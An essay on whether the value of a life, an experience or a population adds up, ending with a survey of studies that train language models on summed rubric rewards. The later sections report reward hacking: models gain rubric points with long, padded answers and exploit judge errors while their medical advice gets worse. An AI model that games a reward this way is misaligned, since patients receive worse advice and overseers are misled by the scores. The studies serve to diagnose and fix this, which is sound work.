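Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on improvement. Suppose a 25-year-old can either live to 75 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of living to 125 and dying at once. Both options offer 50 more years on average, so if every year is equally good and their values add up, the options are equally good. Chappell thinks the 25-year-old should refuse the gamble, and not just out of caution, because another hundred years wouldn't be twice as good as another fifty.

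Years can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. For someone who would otherwise die within a year, twenty more years might be worth more than twenty times as much as one more year, because they would allow enough time to raise a family. Rescaling the value of each year wouldn't help the additivist, since a hundred equally valuable years would still total twice as much as fifty.

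Chappell stipulates that the later years are no worse in themselves, which answers the objection that they would be worse because, say, they would be repetitive. But they are thought to add less because people could achieve most of what they want in the first fifty years. An additivist can count those achievements instead of the years, as Dorsey does. The example is therefore stronger evidence against adding up the value of years than against additivism in general.

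### The cold-water experiment

Chappell also discusses an experiment in which people seemed to prefer more pain to less. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. When they later chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) picked the longer one, as did 24 of 37 people in a replication.

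This choice violates temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding painful moments to the end of an episode can only make it worse. Any sum satisfies the rule, because adding a negative number lowers the total. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) thought the rule had the force of a logical principle.

The students' choices fit a different rule, which averages the worst moment and the last one. They rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. The mean rating at 60 seconds was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, where it fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds. If we treat the ratings at 60 seconds as the worst, the rule gives 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

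Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students made a mistake. The students chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and such memories depend little on how long the pain lasted. The researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

Chappell suggests taking the students at their word. We usually give more weight to people's considered judgements than to their wishes of the moment, such as the wish for pain to stop. The students also said that the longer trial caused less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues call this simply wrong, since the longer trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. Chappell replies that it is wrong only if "overall discomfort" means the sum of the discomfort at each moment, which is the point in dispute.

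That reply is fair for this question, but the students' other answers are harder to defend. On average, they rated the longer trial as less cold at its coldest moment, although the lowest temperature was the same in both trials. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but students who made this error also tended to say that the longer trial caused less discomfort. Chappell acknowledges that some students made factual errors and points out that this doesn't discredit the rest. Still, a memory error seems the more likely explanation. Velleman's reasons for caring about order don't apply here either, because the warmer water doesn't redeem the first minute or make it part of an achievement.

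### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a system often has to take many steps, as a robot does when it crosses a room. The usual objective is to maximise the expected total of the rewards it receives along the way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can treat any goal as maximising such a total, an idea called the reward hypothesis.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which record everything the system observed and did, and between gambles that lead to different histories. Four of their axioms are the standard ones for expected utility:

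- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains so when we mix each of them with the same chance of C, and mixing can't create a preference that wasn't there before.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

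If preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give each history *h* a value *u(h)* so that better gambles have a higher expected value. We can then always construct rewards that sum to these values. Each step *t* earns the amount by which it changes the value of the history:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h)$$

If an empty history is worth 0, the intermediate values cancel and the rewards add up to the value of the complete history. This method works for any values because it calculates the parts from the wholes, as with Brown's atomic parts. But the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened earlier, so calculating it may require a complete memory of the past.

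Designers usually want a reward that depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the same step comes before either of two histories. The axiom requires that this step multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. The value of a step followed by a history is then

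$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

If γ is always 1, this is a plain sum. The axiom then means that if you face an even chance of a good history and a bad one, you shouldn't care which of the two an extra step would delay.

### When the order of the steps matters

A preference for improvement can violate the fifth axiom in just two steps. Suppose that well-being at each step is either 2 or 8, and that the value of the sequence is the sum of the two levels plus half of any rise or minus half of any fall. (The numbers are invented.)

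| First step | Second step | Sum of the levels | Value of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

If the reward depends only on the current level, the improving and declining sequences contain the same two rewards in a different order, so a plain sum gives both the same total. Bowling and colleagues' factor γ doesn't solve this, because these values require a factor of 3 and γ can't exceed 1.

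Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, allow larger factors. They replace the fifth axiom with memorylessness, the axiom that what has already happened never affects which of two futures is better. They prove that memorylessness and the four standard axioms together give each step a reward and a reward multiplier, a positive number that scales everything that follows. In the example, each step could earn half its level and have a multiplier of 3. The improving sequence is then worth 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 and the declining one 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. This amounts to Slote's proposal that later goods count for more.

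Preferences can be represented without the multiplier only if they satisfy a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Roughly, additivity requires a later event to make the same *amount* of difference whatever came before, while memorylessness requires only that the difference be in the same direction.

A multiplier resembles Dancy's intensifiers because it lets an earlier step make later ones count for more or less. But it is positive, so it can't turn something good into something bad. Suppose a concert has two pieces, each a song or a piano solo, and is worth 1 if the pieces differ and 0 if they are the same. A song is the better second piece after a piano solo but the worse one after a song. This violates memorylessness, so rewards and multipliers that depend only on the current piece can't represent the goal.

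Both pairs of examples become additive if we put the relevant history into the state, the information on which the reward can depend. If the state includes the previous piece, the second piece can get a reward of 1 whenever it differs from the first. If the state includes the previous level of well-being, the reward for each step can be its level plus half the change. The improving sequence then totals 2 + 11 = 13, and the declining one totals 8 − 1 = 7. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recommend this for goals that depend on the past.

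Adding history to the state resembles the additivist's search for better parts. The reward is now attached to "a song after a piano solo" instead of "a song", just as desert replaced happiness in Kant's ranking. But the engineer has to record whatever history the new part includes. To capture a preference for improvement, the state only needs to include the previous level. To distinguish Velleman's two marriages, which contain the same levels in the same order, it would also need to include who was married to whom.

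This remedy doesn't help with goals that violate the four standard axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the completeness axiom excludes goals involving incomparable values, which some philosophers think happiness and justice are. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. For example, a delivery company might want as many deliveries as possible while keeping expected accidents below a limit. A risky plan could break the limit by itself but be acceptable when mixed with a safe one. Recording more history wouldn't help, because the limit applies across all the histories that might occur and a record covers only one.

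### Adding up people

Chappell extends the argument about lives to populations. Adding people whose lives are good but mediocre might make the world worse, just as adding mediocre paintings might spoil a collection of masterpieces. Whether we should add up the value of people's lives seems to matter a great deal for decisions about the distant future, because vast numbers of people might exist then.

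Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We could raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, favours creating the new people if there are enough of them. Average utilitarianism never does, because the average would stay below 1.5 instead of rising to 2.

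This changes if there is also a large background population whose existence and welfare our choice doesn't affect. Suppose it contains ten trillion individuals with an average welfare of 0, and we could create 100 billion new people. Raising the welfare of the existing people would bring the overall average to about 0.002, while creating the new people would bring it to about 0.016, so average utilitarianism now favours creating them too.

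To see why, suppose that the background population has *N* members with an average welfare of *c*, and we add *n* people with a welfare of *w*. The average rises by

$$\frac{n(w - c)}{N + n}$$

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n(w − c)* divided by a constant. Each new person therefore adds their welfare minus *c*, as in critical-level utilitarianism, an additive theory. The surroundings still determine *c*, but they have the same effect on every option.

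Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for many other theories. Several that value equality come to agree with prioritarianism, an additive theory that gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. This happens because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. One exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person ranked just below them. With a large background population, this theory comes to give absolute priority to the worse off, which no sum of ordinary numbers can represent.

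The background population could be very large. A cautious estimate is that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Even when animals count for less because of their smaller brains and shorter lives, Tarsney and Thomas put the equivalent number at about 2.3 × 10¹³, thousands of times the present human population.

They compare two improvements to calculate how much this could matter. One prevents a catastrophe, so that 10¹⁷ future people exist with a welfare of 2. The other raises the welfare of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, average utilitarianism values preventing the catastrophe about twice as much as raising present people's welfare. With 10¹³ background individuals at an average welfare of 0, it values prevention about 4,000 times as much, and with 10²⁰, about 40 million times as much, which is almost the same ratio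 as on the additive theory.

An average utilitarian could avoid this by ignoring everyone outside the part of the world we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and could lead two people who accept the same theory to work against each other. Most choices would also barely change the number of wild animals at each level of welfare over the next century, so a large background population would remain even within the part we can affect.

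Their result shows that the dispute has little effect on many choices that change only a small part of a very large whole, but it doesn't show that values sum. The same may be true of some choices within a life, such as how to spend one afternoon. But the proofs don't cover Velleman's view, on which a brief event can change the significance of many years. For example, a late confession that takes five minutes might change what a thirty-year marriage contributed to someone's life.

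## What happened when language models were trained on summed criteria

If a medical answer fails to tell a patient with a dangerous symptom to go to hospital, its sound advice about rest and fluids is worth very little. A summed reward gives that advice the same credit whether or not the answer tells the patient to go. Several research groups have trained language models on such sums and compared summing with other ways of combining the same criteria.

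### A sum and an overall rating

An example from the training data of Gunjal and colleagues shows how summing criteria can give the wrong answer a higher score. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula puts his full requirement at 780 milliequivalents, but a safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, one for applying the formula and one for recommending the safe dose, and an important criterion for using the patient's measurements correctly.

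With essential criteria worth 1.0 and important ones worth 0.7, an answer that recommends 150 without explanation scores 1.0. One that works through the formula with the right measurements but then recommends all 780 in four hours scores 1.7.

A judge that rates the whole answer can mark it down for the dangerous dose, whatever else it gets right. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with either the weighted sum or a single overall rating from a judge that had read the whole rubric. They tested the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria from physicians, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These are the scores they first published, in July 2025:

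| Test | Model that wrote the rubrics | Sum | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.311 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.319 |
| GPQA Diamond | o3-mini | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 30.3% | 36.6% |

Training on an overall rating did better than training on summed criteria in all four comparisons, although the science scores varied by as much as five points between runs. The overall rating did better even on HealthBench, where the score is itself a sum of criteria.

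This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of addition, because a judge that rates a whole answer can also respond to things outside the criteria. The judge doesn't seem to have relied much on the weights. In another test of overall ratings, models scored 0.376 when the judge saw no weights and 0.372 when it saw them.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests summing more directly, because it keeps the criteria fixed and also measures quality with criteria not used in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, most of which had rubrics with dozens of criteria, and scored its answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly,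 that physicians wrote for recurring situations.

Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same thing happened in all three training runs. It also happened with a model twice the size, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training and checked the model every 50 steps, most of the drop came in the first 50, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8 after 300 steps.

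The trained model's answers were also about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters. This answer failed both of the physicians' criteria that apply to the message. The first is that an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second is that the answer must ask for the missing details that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or give advice for each likely situation.

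The researchers explain the fall by *compensation*: a response that misses the most important criterion can win back the points with easier ones. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model's response meets criterion $i$. If every criterion has a positive weight, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = \frac{w_1 p_1 + \dots + w_n p_n}{w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

When criteria have equal weight, raising any $p_i$ by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the reward, however difficult the criterion is. A small model can easily add a reminder to drink fluids, but it can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to decide how urgently a patient needs care. If the two earn the same credit, adding the reminder is the easier way to raise the reward.

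This argument is about incentives and doesn't prove what training will do, so the researchers first tested the incentives without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Both changes are no larger than the roughly 1-point effect of rewording an answer without changing its meaning. An answer could therefore earn a higher reward after losing its most important advice if it also named a medical term from the rubric.

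### Ruling out other causes

Halving the maximum length during training made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. The model may have gained the extra points by writing long answers, but shortening them didn't bring back the missing decisions.

Better weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and gave unnecessary tests a negative weight. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than before. This is useful for rubric writers to know because adjusting weights is the easiest fix to try.

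To test whether the training data was at fault, the researchers trained a model to imitate answers supplied with the same collection of rubrics. Each answer had been chosen as the best of six by rubric score. This model's appropriateness *rose* to 66.3, and it covered the rubrics as well as any of the models trained on rewards. A model can therefore score high on the rubrics and still answer appropriately. This control rules out bad data, but it doesn't show that summing is to blame, because imitation differs from reward training in other ways too.

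Scores fell under all three judges, but by different amounts, so the direction of the result is more secure than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored the main results, measured a fall of 28 points. A judge from the same family as the one used in training measured a fall of only about 8, from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, gave much lower scores throughout, but its scores also dropped a lot, from 33.7 to 14.4.

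### Counting criteria only together

The most informative test left the wording of every criterion unchanged and altered only how the criteria earned credit. The researchers divided each rubric into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of its criteria. If each criterion in a group is met independently of the others, the expected credit for a group with total weight $W$ is

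$$W \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

In an invented example, a group makes up a tenth of the rubric and has three equally weighted criteria: a correct decision about urgency, with a 10% chance of being met, and two easier criteria, with chances of 50% and 90%. Under a sum, raising the 50% chance to 100% adds 1.67 points out of 100, as does raising the chance of a correct decision from 10% to 60%. Under grouping, the first improvement adds only 0.45 points and the second adds 2.25, because the easier criteria are worth little unless the model also gets the decision right.

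In the full method, ProRubric, a language model also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the credit for the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The table compares these rewards with the sum. The last two rows show the results after the researchers added to the rubric a criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking.

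| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Full method | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Sum with the extra criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Full method with the extra criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the 28 points lost under the sum, and a single overall rating recovered nearly 40%. These two results are the best evidence that summing itself caused some of the loss, because the criteria were worded identically. In medicine, the full method did no better than the much simpler overall rating.

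The gains also don't depend on a strict all-or-nothing rule. A version of the full method that gave partial credit for each group of criteria reached 36.3. Putting the whole rubric into a single group gave 36.9, but lower coverage. With a single group, all of the model's responses to a question earned the same reward in about two thirds of cases, and GRPO learns nothing when the rewards are identical. This can happen in the bicarbonate example because, if all three criteria have to hold together, the short answer with the safe dose and the answer with the dangerous dose both earn nothing.

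Every alternative still left the model well below the 54.1 it started with. One reason is that the groups themselves are added up. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the full method turned 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, so an answer that misses it can still earn 174 of the 233 points. The model's answers remained more than three times as long as before training.

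Another reason appears in the edited answers. Grouping removed the reward for merely naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. This is probably because many of the answers had already failed the group containing the recommendation, so they were getting no credit for that group before the deletion.

The extra criterion complicates the case against addition. Including it in the ordinary sum raised appropriateness to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But an additivist could fairly say that the rubric had lacked something important and that the sum improved once it was included. The criterion was also heavily weighted, at between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of all the others.

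### Where the sum did better

The researchers also trained models on science questions, dialogue and writing. They then showed two judges pairs of answers, without a rubric, and asked which was better overall. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the answer from the model trained on the sum to the one from the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
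|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% |
| Science | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | 100% | 99% |

Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna preferred it only narrowly in dialogue. They disagreed almost completely in science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but also more repetitive. The judges seem to have weighed these qualities differently. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed almost none of the trained model's answers it had preferred when it scored them separately for repetition.

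Some of the variation depends on what the criteria require. Many medical criteria check whether an answer mentions something, so a bare mention can earn credit. A science criterion may require a derivation, and in 195 of 300 science answers, naming an item left the reward unchanged. The researchers could not explain why writing improved. The sum can be the better reward when a task requires breadth. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that scores how much an answer covers, the 4B model scored 62.9 with the sum and 61.1 with the full method.

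All these judges were language models. On a set of answers that physicians had also marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with a physician's verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was much wider on criteria about complex responses, where the scores were 0.45 and 0.57. The judges also gave conflicting results on whether the full method improved on the untrained medical model. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the full method's answers in 67% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

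### Missing criteria and mistaken verdicts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had already found a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics. Strong judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original one. The gains were mainly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and concision declined. They concluded that the rubrics had left out important ways for an answer to fail. Every criterion in their data had a positive weight, so an answer could lose credit for omitting something but not for adding something useless.

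The two explanations are compatible. Summing rewards each easy addition, and a rubric without a criterion for relevance doesn't penalize it. In the medical experiment, grouping the criteria and adding the missing one each recovered about 8 or 9 points, and combining both kinds of repair worked best. Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for their explanation is correlational, since they didn't train a model on a more complete rubric.

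*From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives more support to those who blame the criteria. It kept the criteria and the verdicts fixed and found no consistent benefit from new weights or from combining the scores in a hierarchy. But it tested scoring, not training, and a scoring rule that works well on ordinary answers can work badly once a model has learned to write answers that exploit it. Still, reweighting also failed in the medical experiment.

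One can separate faults of addition from faults of measurement by asking whether a perfect judge would remove the problem. With a perfect judge, the dangerous bicarbonate answer would still score 1.7 and the safe one 1.0, and any criterion missing from the rubric would still be missing. But if a judge gives credit for something an answer doesn't contain, the verdict itself is wrong, and the error will affect any method of combining verdicts.

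Mahmoud and colleagues also measured this last problem. They trained some models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models check the verdicts. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly received credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

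In a third of the mistaken verdicts, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. This kind of error matters for grouping, which requires the judge to notice when any one of several criteria is unmet. Grouping is meant to fix a problem with summing, but it can require more accurate judging.

Other work studies errors in the verdicts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, plus random error. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures how far the training judge overrates a model compared with a stronger judge. Each judge's verdicts are summed with the same weights, so the gap between the two scores comes from the verdicts, not from the summing.

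### Making credit depend on other criteria

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the sum but let the weights vary. They point out that some criteria deserve credit only if others hold. Good use of evidence should count for less if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, starts with a map of these dependencies, which a language model draws up for each rubric before training. If a criterion's prerequisite fails, the criterion keeps only part of its credit: 60% for a weak prerequisite and 20% for a strong one. If a criterion applies only under some condition and the condition fails, it keeps nothing. Because verdicts are uncertain, the method works with probabilities. When criterion $i$ depends on criterion $j$, its adjusted score is

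$$q_i = p_i\,[\,q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda\,]$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for the criterion, $q_j$ is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit kept if that prerequisite fails. If a criterion has several prerequisites, the method multiplies its score by one such factor for each. It then adds up the adjusted scores with their usual weights.

If the safe dose is a strong prerequisite for the other two bicarbonate criteria, the answer with the dangerous dose earns 20% of 1.7, or 0.34. The short safe answer still earns 1.0, so it now correctly ranks higher. But the dangerous answer still earns more than an answer that recommends nothing, which would get 0. A failed prerequisite in GEAR can reduce another criterion's credit but can't turn it into a penalty, so GEAR can't represent confidence that improves correct advice and makes wrong advice worse.

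Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. The table gives their average scores on the three tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates, which cancel all credit when a prerequisite fails, did worse than the plain sum, probably because a single mistaken verdict can cancel credit the answer deserved. GEAR's advantage also depends on having the right dependencies. On the medical test, GEAR scored 62.9 and the plain sum scored 56.7, but a version of GEAR with randomly rearranged dependencies scored 55.8.

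For the third row, Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the criterion that depends on it, as Zimmerman's preference for more specific states would suggest, and then summed the scores as usual. This achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement. It keeps the weights fixed but gives up scoring each criterion independently.

Lv and colleagues also measured how much credit went to criteria whose prerequisites had failed. It fell from 0.0922 under the sum to 0.0032 under GEAR, which is almost guaranteed because GEAR is designed to remove such credit. A more informative result is that GEAR kept only 27% of the credit on average when a criterion and its prerequisite both held. On 300 cases labelled by people, it kept 65%, compared with 23% for strict gates.

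In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answers to those trained on the sum in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medicine or law was correct. Lv and colleagues didn't report a separate measure like appropriateness, so some of GEAR's answers may have scored higher but served patients worse.

### Treating verdicts as evidence

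In the designs so far, each criterion or group of criteria has some value of its own. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* instead treats the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, comes from educational testing, where a student's answers are evidence of ability and some questions give more evidence than others.

Each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which describes how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. A response of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

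$$P = \Phi(a(z - b))$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the question and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a starting assumption that most responses are near average.

In an invented example, three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each has a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A response that meets only the two easier criteria gets an estimated quality of 0.34. One that meets only the two harder criteria gets 0.25, because a good response would rarely fail the easiest. A sum with equal weights would give both the same reward.

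The amount a verdict adds to the reward now depends on the other verdicts. This comes from a choice about measurement, not from the criteria affecting each other's value. If the method used the logistic, a slightly different S-shaped curve, it would rank responses exactly as a weighted sum does, with each criterion's discrimination as its weight. Meeting one more criterion also always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same, so the method can't represent a feature that is good in one answer and bad in another.

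Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria, averaged over four datasets, after training with this reward than after training with the sum. The gains in medicine and science were larger on difficult criteria, from 2.8 to 5.6 points, which suggests that the model relied less on easy criteria for credit. However, the overall difference was −0.2 points for a smaller model and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers ran each training condition only once.

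The clearer benefit is that the method saves time. It can choose only the most informative criteria, and with half the criteria it came within 0.1 points of a sum that used them all, while cutting judging time by about half. In every comparison, models trained with the method also gave shorter answers than models trained with the sum, although there was no test of whether those answers were more appropriate.

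The method assumes that a rubric measures a single quality, and that verdicts are independent once we know how much of that quality a response has. The researchers found that quality explained 73% to 85% of the connection between pairs of verdicts. Most of the remainder came from criteria with similar wording, which partly count the same evidence twice. The first assumption fails when a rubric contains trade-offs, such as thoroughness against brevity, because no single quality can explain why a response does well on one criterion and badly on the other.

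### Equal weights with unequal effects

Many judges give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, which can distort a sum even if every criterion deserves the same weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that compare how likely the judge is to answer "yes" and "no" to each criterion. It defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the average difference between its scores for responses that meet it and its scores for responses that don't.

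Summing a judge's scores on different criteria assumes that the scores are on the same scale. Suppose instead that a response's score rises by 5 for meeting criterion A, 5 for B, and 20 for C, perhaps because C is easier to check. Even if all three criteria have the same weight, a response that meets only C gains 20 points, while one that meets both A and B gains 10. The response that meets fewer criteria gets the higher reward.

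Using the correct labels, Fan and colleagues divided each score by its criterion's gain, so that meeting any criterion would add 1. This made the rewards less accurate. The share of groups in which the reward ranked every response correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by the gain also rescales the judge's random errors. An error of 4 points becomes 0.2 for criterion C but 0.8 for criterion A, which is almost as much as meeting a criterion adds.

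In principle, unequal gains help as often as they hurt, because the better response may be the one that meets the high-gain criterion. The raw scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, and 86% when it favoured the worse one.

Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. For each group of responses, their method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and replaces any score outside that range with the nearer of the two. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. Switching to a stronger judge raised it to 84.9% without any change to the sum, as expected if the fault lies in measurement.

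Limiting the scores had a larger effect in training. A model that started at 43.3 on a writing test reached 45.8 with the raw scores and 52.2 with the limited ones, averaged over three runs. But Fan and colleagues define the correct order by counting how many criteria each response meets, so they assume that summing accurate verdicts gives the right order. Even with perfectly accurate scores, their method would rank the dangerous bicarbonate answer above the safe one, because the dangerous answer meets two criteria and the safe answer meets one.
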